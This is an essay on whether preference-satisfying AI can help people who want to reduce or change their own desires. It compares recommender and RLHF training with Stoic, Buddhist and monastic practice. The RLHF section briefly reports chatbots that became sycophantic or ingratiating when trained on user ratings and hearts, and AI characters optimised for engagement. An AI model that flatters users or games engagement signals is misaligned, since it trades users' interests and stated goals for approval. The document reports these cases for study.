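# Preference-satisfying AI and the wish to reduce or change one's own desires

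## What is a desire about one's desires, and what is a preference-satisfying AI?

A shopper buys things online almost every night and wishes she did not want to. Her desire for another pair of boots is a first-order desire, a desire for something other than her own desires. Her wish to stop wanting boots is a second-order desire, a desire about what she desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made these terms standard in 1971, and technical papers on AI often call a second-order desire a meta-preference. Stoic, Buddhist and ascetic teachers addressed such wishes many centuries earlier, and held that people do better to weaken or give up some desires than to satisfy them.

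A preference-satisfying assistant is an AI system that developers train or design to give users what their choices, ratings or requests show they prefer. The term covers the feed in a shopping app as well as a chatbot such as ChatGPT. This is usually straightforward, as when someone wants boots and the software finds them. It is harder when a shopper wants the boots but also wants help reducing or changing that desire.

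A second-order desire can support the desire it concerns, as when a runner enjoys running and is glad to enjoy it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that a person can like or dislike a thing, and can also like or dislike that fact about themselves. Enjoying a film while wishing one did not is a "guilty pleasure". They add that someone with a guilty pleasure may have no wish to lose it. The shopper, however, does want her desires to be different in future.

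### Four wishes that sound alike

"I wish I didn't want to" can express at least four wishes, and help with one of them may be useless for another.

The shopper may want to resist her desire for boots. The desire can then stay as strong as it is, as long as she does not act on it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to take the drug, wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. Similarly, the shopper wants the boots, wants to keep her money, and would like to act on the desire to keep her money. Another of Frankfurt's examples, in a summary from Pomona College, shows that having a desire is separate from acting on it. A doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. For a shopper who wants to resist, a lock on her bank card after ten o'clock would be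 enough.

She may instead want the desire to weaken, so that she can get through an evening without a struggle. The card lock does little for this wish, since she could still lie awake thinking about boots. Getting fewer sale emails or removing the shopping app from her phone might help. A month without purchases would satisfy the wish to resist, but it wouldn't show whether she wants boots any less.

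Or she may want to replace the desire with another. One of the two authors, Ashton or Franklin, dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, from a sense of missing out on a whole branch of cooking. Similarly, the shopper might wish that she wanted to draw at eleven at night. This wish doesn't require her to want less in total. An assistant that only removed the shopping would fulfill half of her wish and leave her evening empty.

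The last possibility is that she wants to be less attached to desires in general, whether for boots, praise or comfort. The title of Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, which compares Frankfurt with Buddhism, captures the difference between this wish and the wish to resist a desire. Someone who wants to resist wants the right desire to determine what she does, while someone who wants less attachment wants all her desires to have less hold on her. Such a person might still buy boots now and then, and not much mind when the shop has sold out. Taking up drawing would not help her if she came to crave it as she used to crave boots.

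People mix these wishes and move between them. The shopper may not know which she has, and an assistant can't determine it from "help me stop" alone.

### How systems learn what people prefer

Recommender systems, the software that decides which items from a large stock each user sees, learn mainly from behaviour. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes the process on social media, following an account by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A quick filter then cuts what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 that could plausibly interest this user. A ranking model scores each of the 500 by how engaging it is likely to be, and a final pass rearranges the list, for instance so that one creator does not fill it. A simplified version of the scoring formula runs:

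Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

Pr stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user lingers on the item. The weights reflect how much the platform values each outcome, so here a predicted share counts as much as ten predicted likes. The subtractions show that platforms do not rank by engagement alone. Still, every term about the user is a forecast of what she will do, and none concerns whether she wants to be someone who does it. The forecasts rest mainly on her past behaviour and that of people who behave like her. If she pauses over a pair of boots for twelve seconds, the next pair will probably rank higher.

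Platforms have refined these signals over time. YouTube added watch time in 2012 after learning that a click did not mean someone had watched the video. YouTube now says its signals include what viewers watch, ignore or dismiss, how long they watch, what they like and share, and how they answer surveys. The surveys are a different kind of evidence because YouTube uses them to ask viewers for an opinion.

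AI shopping agents, which search a catalogue and suggest products in response to a request, use much of this method. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a test and training environment for such agents, uses logged customer interactions from three Amazon categories and the clothing chain H&M. An agent scores well by recovering the items in the log. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), a similar environment for Chinese e-commerce, a good assistant should clarify the customer's goals in conversation and infer preferences from profiles and past behaviour. Its rewards depend on getting the product's category, attributes, options and price right. Both environments assume that the customer is there to find a product.

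Chatbots learn preferences in another way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which one they prefer, because comparing two answers is far easier than writing an ideal one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In one real comparison, a user asked who the president of South Africa was, and one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent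 source.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. Suppose the shopper asks a chatbot for boots. Answer A lists five pairs on sale, and answer B asks whether she would like to sleep on it. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will pick A. Training works backwards from known choices, looking for the scores that make them as probable as possible. If 90 people in 100 picked A, the gap between the scores would grow to about 2.2.

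*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the percentage, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent. The winning answer only has to be better than the other answer on the screen, so it may not be good. If nobody ever writes an answer like B, we can't learn from comparisons that people would have preferred it.

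The formula assumes that people choose, perhaps with some random error, whatever they value most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption to rational choice theory in economics. The paper finds much the same assumption in research on recommender systems, which treats the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one she finds most rewarding. In the shopper's case, it is disputed whether she chooses what she values most.

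It also matters who chooses. In standard RLHF the comparisons come from annotators, who are often paid, work to written guidelines, and don't have the user's craving for boots. Companies also collect preferences from the people who use the product. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later judged that this change, among others, may have made the model more sycophantic, or too ready to please. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. The chatbot trained with the most weight on this signal received 28 per cent more hearts in a live test. Training that pushed too hard for hearts also produced replies that ended with "Bye! Sending Love!"

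Using human annotators is no safeguard if they are asked to judge engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained Bradley–Terry reward models on their choices. To select further training examples, the team also used a prediction of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long tests, the strongest versions increased engagement depth by up to 19.4 per cent. If a user wanted to spend fewer evenings talking to an AI character but failed, those tests would have counted each failure as a gain.

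RLHF is now only one part of the training a language model receives after its initial training on text. Lambert describes other stages, including one that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. A computer cannot check in the same way whether a reply is right for someone who wants boots but wishes she did not want them.

### Four things an assistant could serve

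"Giving people what they want" can refer to several aims, which call for different actions when wants conflict. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating instructions, preferences and interests as distinct targets for an AI system. Preferences can be further divided into revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person chooses or does, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Both have known weaknesses, because choices depend on the available options and answers depend on the wording of the question.

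Suppose that at 11:40 p.m. the shopper types, "Find me black ankle boots under £90." Her order history shows that when she shops this late, she usually spends more than the limit she names and also buys a bag. In January, when the assistant asked about her goals for the year, she said she wanted to stop shopping at night.

An assistant that follows the request finds black ankle boots under £90 and stops there, without bringing up January or suggesting a bag.

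An assistant that satisfies her revealed preference relies on her order history. It shows her a pair at £110, because she is likely to buy it, and a matching bag. It might send her an offer the next evening before she asks for anything.

If the assistant serves her stated preferences, her January answer counts. The assistant could remind her of what she said and offer to keep the boots in a list until morning. But her message tonight also states a preference, so the assistant needs a reason to rank a general aim from January above a specific request she has just made. One possible reason is that the aim is more stable. Ashton and Franklin hold that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, and give the example of a fast-food restaurant, which can change what a person wants to eat now without changing their wish to be healthy.

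Serving her interests means doing what is good for her, and this could overrule everything so far. If the rent is due on Friday and her account is nearly empty, the assistant may help most by telling her so. If her only winter boots leak and the sale ends at midnight, she should probably buy the boots, whatever she said in January. But someone has to decide what her interests are. Many theories identify them with idealised preferences, the ones she would have with full information, time to think and nobody pressing her. Matija Franklin and colleagues reply in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Anyone who gives her calm, informed wishes more weight than her midnight ones has already taken a side between her desires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold the assistant to the norms that people could agree on for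 a good assistant, much as they expect a decent shop assistant to sell boots without preying on the customer.

### Where the difficulty lies

A system built to satisfy preferences can in principle help someone want less, because "I want to stop wanting these things" expresses a preference like any other. If a shopper types this to a chatbot trained to follow instructions, it can act on her request by hiding the sales or holding her basket until morning.

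The problem is the evidence such systems learn from. The shopper acts on her first-order desires every night, and each click, pause and purchase adds to the record of what she likes. Her second-order desire may appear in that record once, in a sentence typed in January, or not at all. Any method that learns from the bulk of her behaviour will therefore learn mostly from the desires she wants to lose. User ratings can have the same bias. Han and colleagues noticed that their model for predicting hearts sometimes gave lower scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. They relied on a separate safety score to limit this. An assistant that kept the shopper to her January plan would also be refusing her something at midnight, but nothing about the purchase would be unsafe enough to affect a safety score.

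## What do Stoic, Buddhist and ascetic traditions ask people to do with their desires?

Stoic, Buddhist and ascetic teachers thought people could train their desires, and left detailed instructions for doing so. They would all recognise the shopper's wish not to want another pair of boots, but they would respond to it differently. A Stoic would say she has misjudged what boots are worth. A Buddhist teacher would look at how a moment of pleasure turns into craving. A monk in the Egyptian desert might tell her to eat less and to describe her thoughts to an older monk.

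### Desire as a judgement of value

Stoicism began in Athens around 300 BC. Much of what survives on how Stoics trained desire comes from Epictetus, a former slave who taught in Greece in the early second century AD and whose pupil Arrian wrote down his classes. The *Handbook of Epictetus*, a short digest also known as the Enchiridion, begins by separating what is up to us, including our opinions, impulses, desires and aversions, from what is not, including our bodies, possessions, reputations and public offices.

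The Stoics count desires among the things that are up to us, although a shopper who wants a pair of boots cannot stop wanting them at will. Living Stoicism (2024), a blog on the Stoic texts, explains that what is up to us is *prohairesis*, the capacity for rational choice, and the use we make of impressions. An impression is the way something strikes a person before they have judged it. The shopper doesn't choose whether boots in a window strike her as a good thing to own, but she can accept or question that impression, and nobody else can do this for her. On the Stoic view, she desires the boots only once she has accepted the impression.

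In the *Discourses*, a record of his classes, Epictetus compares the soul to a money-changer, who may not refuse the emperor's coin. Likewise, the soul cannot help moving towards whatever it takes to be good. Willpower is therefore the wrong way to get rid of a desire. A shopper who believes that a pair of boots would make her life better will go on wanting them even if she stops herself from buying them, so she has to change the belief.

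The second chapter of the *Handbook* gives a reason to do so, which is that people are unfortunate when they fail to get what they desire or when something they want to avoid happens to them. Nobody can guarantee wealth or rule out illness, so anyone who desires to be rich or to avoid illness will sooner or later be miserable. Epictetus also holds that they will be at the mercy of others, because whoever can give or withhold what a person wants is that person's master. No shop could disappoint the shopper if she wanted only to choose well.

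This argument is not enough by itself, since someone might accept the risk of disappointment in order to care about anything at all. The Stoics also needed the claim that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They called everything else indifferent, meaning that having it does not make a life go well or badly. They still ranked some indifferents, such as health and a sufficient income, as "preferred". A sensible person will normally choose these over illness and poverty, as long as the choice does not compromise virtue. Epictetus makes the same point when he says that health is good if a person uses it well and bad if they use it badly. When friends ask him for money, he is willing to get it if someone can show him how to do so and keep his self-respect.

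A Stoic can still buy boots, but she wants them in a different way. Epictetus compares life to a banquet, where a guest takes some of a dish when it comes round, lets it pass when it moves on, and does not reach for it before it arrives. Epictetus also tells a man going to the public baths to expect splashing, jostling and theft, and to say that he wants both to bathe and to keep his choices in good order. If someone steals his clothes, he can still keep his choices in good order.

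### How a Stoic trains

Epictetus says people should train their desires and aversions, their actions and duties, and their care in assenting to impressions. In a passage quoted by the popular website Daily Stoic, he calls the training of desire the most urgent, because strong emotions arise only when we don't get what we want or can't avoid what we want to avoid. He complains that the philosophers of his day skip this training and go straight to clever arguments.

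Epictetus tells beginners to eliminate desire completely "for the time being". In the *Discourses*, he explains that they should abstain from desire for a while so that they can one day desire in line with reason. Beginners still have the wrong idea of what is good, so whatever they desire now will probably be the wrong thing.

The main exercise Epictetus teaches is testing impressions. When something looks attractive or dreadful, the student tells it that it is only an appearance, then asks whether it concerns anything that is up to him. If it does not, he answers, "You are nothing in relation to me." Epictetus wants students to practise from the moment they leave the house, asking the same question whether they see a beautiful stranger, a man mourning his child or a provincial governor. He adds that people control themselves more easily if they can delay. An online basket that holds a pair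 of boots until morning would give a shopper that delay, but she would still have to examine the impression herself.

In a second exercise, students rehearse loss. They start with something small, such as a favourite jug, and say "I am fond of a jug" so that they won't be surprised if it breaks. They work up to kissing a wife or child while remembering that they are mortal. Epictetus recommends picturing death and exile every day, so as never to crave anything to excess. He tells students who lose something to say that they have given it back, as a traveller gives back a room at an inn.

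Other exercises work on habit. In *How we should struggle against appearances*, a chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus says that every habit grows with use, and advises anyone who wants to lose one to do something else in its place. He counts the days since he was last angry. He used to be angry every day, then every other day, then every third, and he says that anyone who goes thirty days without anger should offer a sacrifice of thanks. He advises a person inclined to pleasure to lean too far the other way for a while. He also warns against showing off, and asks students who tell everyone that they drink only water whether that is why they drink it.

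### Epicurus and the sorting of desires

Epicurus, who founded a rival school in Athens at about the same time as the first Stoics, thought the good was pleasure, by which he mainly meant freedom from pain and anxiety. His *Letter to Menoeceus* divides desires into natural and empty ones. Some natural desires are necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or life itself, and the rest are merely natural. An ancient note on his doctrines lists wanting a drink when thirsty as necessary, wanting expensive food as merely natural, and wanting crowns and statues in one's honour as empty.

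The shopper's desire for boots can fall under any of these headings. Wanting dry feet is necessary, and wanting softer leather is natural but unnecessary. Wanting boots that colleagues will envy is empty, because it rests on a false opinion and no number of pairs will satisfy it. Epicurus advised people to ask what would happen if they fulfilled each desire and what would happen if they did not. He did not object to luxury when it was available, and thought that people who need it least enjoy it most. He recommended having fewer desires because it makes life more pleasant. Stoics would reject this reason, because they do not count pleasure as a good or pain as an evil.

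### Craving and the desire to act

Buddhist teachings are concerned with how a desire arises and whether it clings. In the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, the Buddha's first sermon, he warns five monks against two extremes, devotion to sensual pleasure and devotion to self-affliction, according to a translation at the online library Access to Insight. He then sets out four noble truths. The first is that life involves suffering, which includes not getting what one desires. The second is that suffering originates in craving, or *taṇhā* in Pali, the language of the early texts. Another translation at Access to Insight lists craving for sense pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. The third truth is that suffering stops when this craving completely stops.

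Buddhist texts explain craving as one step in a chain of causes. Contact with an object produces a feeling (*vedanā*), which may be pleasant, painful or neutral. Feeling gives rise to craving, and craving gives rise to clinging (*upādāna*). For example, a shopper sees a pair of boots and feels brief pleasure. She wants the pleasure to continue, or to be hers. Soon she is attached to the boots and to the idea of herself as someone who owns them, and she would be upset to find them sold out. *Desire Is as Desire Does*, an essay on a California State University website, describes this as a cycle that grows stronger each time it isn't broken.

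Buddhist practice intervenes between feeling and craving. A practitioner can still find boots pleasant to look at, but she learns to notice the pleasant feeling and let it pass before it becomes a craving. The Stoic exercise also intervenes early, but it consists of an argument about what is good, whereas the Buddhist one depends more on watching the mind closely.

*From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024) follows Buddhist writers who distinguish craving from another kind of desire, *chanda*. To crave is to chase whatever seems to offer pleasure or try to get rid of whatever seems unpleasant. *Chanda* is the desire for lasting happiness that goes with a mindful and moral life, and a practitioner needs a good deal of it. Tan, a translator of the Pali texts, treats *chanda* as morally neutral and says its value depends on the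 motive behind it. On either view, a calm resolve to change one's desires need not be craving, though a furious wish to be rid of them may be.

Right effort, one of the eight parts of the Buddhist path, applies this distinction through four tasks: bringing about wholesome states of mind that are not yet present, cultivating those that are, avoiding unwholesome states that have not yet arisen, and diminishing those that have. For the shopper, this might mean taking an interest in drawing, going back to it the next evening, keeping the app off her phone, and letting the thought of boots go when it comes. Bombaerts and colleagues stress that right effort involves continually evaluating experience. This makes it different from the popular version of mindfulness, a nonjudgmental attention in which people let go of all reactions. Clinical trials of mindfulness usually test something closer to the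 popular version.

An action may look the same whether or not craving motivates it. In Access to Insight's *Bhikkhuni Sutta*, the Buddha's attendant Ānanda describes a monk who now eats to keep his body alive and support his religious life, not for play, bulk or good looks. Ānanda says that such a monk relies on food to abandon food, and that a monk can likewise rely on craving to abandon craving.

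### Does wanting to end desire defeat itself?

That remark sounds like a contradiction, because a shopper who wants to stop wanting has added one more desire. Three American philosophers argued over this problem in the journal *Philosophy East and West* between 1978 and 1980. Herman, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, argues that people who want to stop all desiring will never succeed. The wish for desirelessness is itself an ordinary, troublesome desire and produces more of them, so some desire always remains. Herman welcomes this conclusion, because someone who truly grasps that there is no way out gives up trying, and this "letting go" is itself the freedom from desire that they were after.

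*There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, by Alt, finds nothing paradoxical in the wish to be free of desire. Alt compares it to jumping, where a person first moves down by bending their knees but is still following the instruction to jump. Alt also finds a gap in Herman's logic. Even if the wish for desirelessness is a kind of desire, it does not follow that desire is permanent, any more than whales being a kind of mammal shows that mammals can't die out. Satisfying a desire also normally ends it, so the wish to be rid of cravings should end once they are gone.

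Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, objects to the comparison with jumping. Nobody told the jumper not to bend their knees, but a student told to give up all desires breaks that instruction by starting with a desire. Visvader prefers the example of a man ordered to own no tools, who has to buy a tool-carrier to take them away. The man can put the carrier down at the end, but the desire to be free of desire is harder to give up because the student has come to trust it. Someone who has removed one desire after another may still have what Visvader calls the desiring mind, and will turn it on whatever is left.

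In *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism*, Herman (1980) replies that he meant a practical impossibility, not a logical one. He compares it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, and do better to put it partly out of sight. Herman thinks desirelessness works the same way.

An early text, *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, contains an older version of the dispute. Ānanda tells Uṇṇābha, a visiting priest, that the aim of the religious life is to abandon desire, and that the path to it includes concentration founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path could never end. Ānanda gets him to agree that he had a desire to come to the monastery that morning, and that it subsided when he arrived. Ānanda says that an *arahant*, a person who has reached liberation, once desired liberation in the same way and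 no longer does.

Ānanda's answer resolves the logical puzzle, since a desire can aim at a state in which it will no longer exist. It is less effective against Visvader's worry, because a man who has reached the monastery will soon want to be somewhere else. The distinction between craving and *chanda* helps more with that worry. The Pali text uses *chanda* both for the desire to be abandoned and for the desire that starts the practice, but an ancient commentary interprets the desire to be abandoned as craving. If only craving must be abandoned, someone can want liberation without adding to what they are trying to lose. Herman had considered the possibility that some desires might be good and useful, but rejected it because he thought Buddhists rejected it too. Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, concludes that the whole exchange rests on a mistaken idea of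 the Buddhist position, and that Buddhism does not seek to end all desire. Visvader himself expects an enlightened person to want tea, a walk and the chance to help others.

Levine reads the tradition more strictly. He takes Buddhism to hold that all desire is bound up with suffering, so that it is wise to reduce desire as such. The *Bhikkhuni Sutta* suggests a middle position. Ānanda allows that a monk who hears of another's liberation may long for the same, or may think "Then why not me?", and that this craving and this conceit can help him reach a point where he gives them up. He makes no such allowance for sex. The translator Bodhi comments that there is no skilful way to use sexuality for this goal, in a note quoted in *The Discourse to a Nun (on Craving)* (Tan, 2005). On this account, some cravings can be useful for a time, but students can't count any craving they like as useful.

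Herman's practical point survives all this. A shopper who checks every hour how little she wants boots is still spending her evening on boots.

### Monks, fasting and possessions

Christian monks adopted some Stoic training almost unchanged. The introduction to *The Teaching of Epictetus* mentions a paraphrase of the *Handbook*, written for monasteries in about the sixth century, that did little more than replace pagan names and allusions with scriptural ones. By then the monks of the Egyptian desert had developed their own discipline, and its best early theorist was Evagrius of Pontus, who died there in 399.

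In his *Praktikos*, a guide to the ascetic life in a hundred short chapters, Evagrius lists eight kinds of thought that trouble monks: gluttony, lust, love of money, sadness, anger, listlessness, vainglory and pride. He says we cannot decide whether such thoughts come, but can decide whether they linger and whether they stir up passion. Epictetus says something similar about impressions, but Evagrius attributes the thoughts to demons. He tells monks to study them as they would an enemy, noting which thoughts come together, in what order and at what times of day. Listlessness, for instance, comes around midday, makes the sun seem to stand still and keeps the monk looking out of the window.

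The monks also used bodily discipline, which Epictetus mostly left to athletes. Evagrius recommends hunger, hard work and solitude against burning desire, and psalms, patience and mercy against anger. He says a monk who longs for varied food should eat only bread and water until he is grateful for a plain mouthful. By learning to tolerate hunger, a monk also practises tolerating other wants. But John Cassian, who lived among the Egyptian monks and later wrote for monasteries in Gaul, warned that too much fasting does as much harm as too much food.

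Christian desert monks faced a version of Herman's difficulty. Evagrius noticed that once a monk has overcome nearly all the other tempting thoughts, he is tempted by vainglory to dwell on his own virtues. The wish to be without desires can be one of the hardest to lose, and success in losing the others makes it stronger. Epictetus described the same problem in people who drank only water and boasted of their abstinence.

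Jainism, an Indian religion that took shape at about the same time as Buddhism, includes non-possession, or *aparigraha*, among its five main vows. Monks and nuns own almost nothing, and monks of the Digambara branch give up even clothes. Laypeople take a milder vow to limit what they own. A layperson with the shopper's habits could decide how many pairs of boots to own before a sale tempts them. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, a classical summary of Jain doctrine, defines possession as infatuation with things, so a poor man who dreams of palaces has not kept the spirit of the vow. Jains think that karma is a fine kind of matter and that passions make it stick to the soul, so owning less helps by leaving fewer things to arouse those passions.

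### Fewer desires, or better ones?

Most of these teachers wanted people to keep some desires. Epictetus told students to abstain from desire for a time so that they could learn to desire well, and the Stoics thought that a wise person would feel joy and wish for what is really good. Evagrius aimed at *apatheia*, freedom from passion, because he thought love grows out of it, and he held that the desiring part of the soul works properly when it longs for virtue. Buddhist practitioners cultivate *chanda* while craving fades. Epicurus came closest to recommending fewer desires for their own sake, but his reason was that a person with few needs enjoys life more.

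The traditions differ more in what they count as success. Suppose the ten o'clock lock on the shopper's bank card has kept her from buying anything for a month. Epictetus would ask whether she still believes the boots would have made her happy. A Buddhist teacher might ask how she feels when she sees a pair she can't have. An Epicurean would ask whether her evenings had become more pleasant. A desert monk would probably think better of the lock than the others, since outward restraint was part of his training, but he would also ask what she thought about once the card was locked.

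Stoics and Buddhists also disagree about the self doing the training. The Stoic student identifies with his capacity for choice and treats everything else as foreign to him. Buddhists deny that any such fixed core exists. Levine describes a person as a stream of feelings and beliefs with nothing stable underneath. Epictetus would approve of a shopper who says "the real me doesn't want these boots", but a Buddhist teacher might tell her that her idea of a "real me" is another attachment.

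### Teachers and companions

All of these traditions expected people to need help from others, at least at first. A person's judgement is part of what needs repair, so somebody else has to check it. One man on his way to Rome visited Epictetus only to hear a famous speaker while he waited for a ship. Epictetus told him that visiting a philosopher means examining each other's opinions: "if I have any bad opinion, take it away."

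Stoic teachers sometimes discouraged pupils on purpose. Epictetus says that his teacher, Musonius Rufus, tried to put pupils off because he thought a naturally good mind would return to philosophy as a thrown stone returns to the ground. When one student complains that he is ill and wants to go home, Epictetus tells him to go, unless he is doing something at the school that improves his will.

For Epictetus, company mattered as much as teaching. He warns that people who spend time with others will either become like them or win them over. Beginners are usually the ones who change, because the others speak from conviction while students repeat phrases from class. He therefore advises beginners to keep away from old companions for a time, and even to leave home, as doctors send patients to a different climate.

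In Buddhist communities, members corrected one another through formal procedures. In the *Bhikkhuni Sutta*, a nun sends word to Ānanda that she is gravely ill. The commentary explains that she was pretending because she desired him. Without accusing her, Ānanda talks about food, craving, conceit and sex until she gets up from her bed and confesses. He accepts her confession on behalf of the community and says that people grow by seeing their faults and making amends.

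The desert monks went furthest in handing their judgement over to their elders. Young monks told an elder all their thoughts, including the shameful ones, because they believed that a thought loses much of its strength once spoken aloud. They also did what the elder told them. In one well-known story, an elder plants a dry stick and tells John the Dwarf to water it every day, though John has to walk all night to fetch the water. After three years the stick bears fruit, and the elder carries it to the church as the fruit of obedience. The task was deliberately pointless because it was meant to teach John not to insist on his own will, but this kind of obedience also gave a bad elder a great deal of power.

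### Does detachment give up on love and justice?

Someone who needs nothing from the world may stop caring what happens to other people in it. Martha Nussbaum makes this criticism of the Stoics in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), her study of ethics in the Greek and Roman schools. She admires their idea that philosophy can treat emotions by examining the beliefs in them, and their respect for reason in every human being. But she argues that they give up too much for calm, because loving someone means being open to losing them. If hunger, torture and slavery do no real harm to a person's good, it is also hard to explain why anyone should be so concerned to stop them.

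Epictetus offers her plenty of evidence. A man who kisses his child while reminding himself that the child is mortal seems to be holding something back. Epictetus tells students to comfort a grieving neighbour, and even to moan with him, but to take care not to moan inwardly. He also says it is better for a slave boy to be bad than for his master to be upset. He is concerned with the master's peace of mind, and says nothing there about whether anyone should own the boy, although he had been a slave himself.

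Stoics reply that detachment frees people to do what they owe to others. Epictetus says that he has no tie to his father, only to the good, but he adds that if the good lies in choosing well, being a good son is part of it. He also says that a man who does not care about the inheritance will find it easier to be a good brother. He expects his students to marry, have children, act as citizens and put up with difficult relatives. He rejects the complaint that a philosopher leaves his country without help, because the philosopher gives it a trustworthy citizen.

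His best example is Helvidius Priscus, a Roman senator whom the emperor Vespasian ordered to stay away from the Senate. Helvidius replied that as long as he was a senator he had to attend and say what he thought right. When the emperor threatened to kill him, he said it was the emperor's part to kill and his own to die without fear. Helvidius was able to disobey because he was not too attached to his life.

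This answers the charge of passivity better than the charge about love. Helvidius shows that someone who fears nothing can stand up to a tyrant, but his example doesn't explain why the tyrant's other victims have suffered anything bad. Stoics can say that justice requires us to feed the hungry, and that food is a preferred indifferent, which gives us a reason to act, but they can't say, as most of us would, that the hungry person's life is going worse. On grief, Nussbaum seems to me right about what Epictetus asks people to give up, and readers have to decide whether the calm is worth that loss.

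Buddhists face a similar objection but answer it differently, because they believe suffering needs to end, whoever has it. Bombaerts and colleagues concede that Buddhism has historically concentrated on the causes of suffering within the individual. They also warn that reducing Buddhism to attention free of all desire leads to quietism, the habit of accepting things as they are, and to collaboration with the social causes of suffering. Engaged Buddhism, a more recent movement, applies the same analysis to institutions. People can ask whether a workplace or an economy is wholesome, just as they can about a habit of mind, and *chanda* supplies the motive to change it.

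The manifesto, which has more than fifty signatories, applies this to the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it. It argues against *The Attention Economy* (2001) by Thomas Davenport and John Beck, who treat attention as a resource for companies to win and suggest that businesspeople who remember that the human brain is mainly a "monkey mind" will be ahead. Bombaerts and colleagues say the industry teaches a morality of its own, which they call "the free flow of easy gratification", in which effort, abstention and delay are not worth the trouble.

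They find the same ideal among the industry's critics. A European Parliament resolution of December 2023 on addictive design calls for attention-seeking features to be off by default and for campaigns that teach self-control. Bombaerts and colleagues support such measures, but think the measures protect users' freedom to pursue whatever they want without addressing whether it is worth wanting. An app that let the shopper switch off sale alerts would satisfy the resolution. Bombaerts and colleagues would also want technology to make her aware of the ideal she has been living by, and to help her turn her attention to relieving other people's suffering as well as her own.

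Bombaerts and colleagues have thin evidence for this diagnosis. They acknowledge that they use one business book and one parliamentary resolution to represent two large bodies of opinion, and they describe the users' hidden morality only tentatively. A liberal critic could also object that a company has no business choosing its customers' ideals, including Buddhist ones. Bombaerts and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that no way of directing attention is neutral, so every design already favours some ideal. That may be true, but it leaves open who should choose the ideal. Unlike a monk who chose his elder or a student who could leave Epictetus's school, a shopper did not choose the people who design her feed.

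## Is wanting less as good as getting what one wants?

The Stoics, Buddhists and desert monks thought many people would live better if they wanted less. Economists and the designers of recommender systems usually assume people live better when they get more of what they want. Both could be right if losing a frustrated desire did a person as much good as fulfilling it. A shopper who stopped wanting a pair of boots she couldn't afford would then be as well off as one who bought them at half price.

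The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being is the natural place to test this idea. In its simplest form, given in *Desire-Fulfilment theory* (Heathwood, 2015), it holds that getting what we want is what is good in itself for us. On standard versions, a desire is satisfied if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person knows about it or feels satisfied. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), gives the example of someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. His life goes worse if they do, even if he never finds out.

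Parfit thinks that only desires about one's own life should count. Someone might meet a sick stranger and strongly want the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers long afterwards, without that person's knowledge, it is hard to believe that the person's own life has improved. Fehige and Wessels (1998) give desires a still larger role. In *Preferences*, a collection they edited, they believe that morality is essentially about welfare, and "welfare all about preferences".

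None of this settles how to add up a person's satisfied and frustrated desires, and the case for wanting less depends on the arithmetic.

### Three ways to count

Suppose that A has ten equally strong desires and satisfies nine of them, while B has only three and satisfies them all.

| Counting rule | A | B | Who is better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net count (satisfactions minus frustrations) | 9 − 1 = 8 | 3 − 0 = 3 | A |
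| Share satisfied | 9/10 = 0.9 | 3/3 = 1 | B |
| Frustrations alone (fewer is better) | 1 | 0 | B |

A can deal with her tenth desire by getting what she wants or by ceasing to want it. If she gets it, her net count rises from 8 to 10, because a minus one becomes a plus one. If she stops wanting it, her net count rises only to 9. By the net count, losing a frustrated desire is good for her, but only half as good as satisfying it. In either case, the share of her desires that are satisfied rises to 1 and the number of frustrated desires falls to 0, so the two options are equally good by either of those measures.

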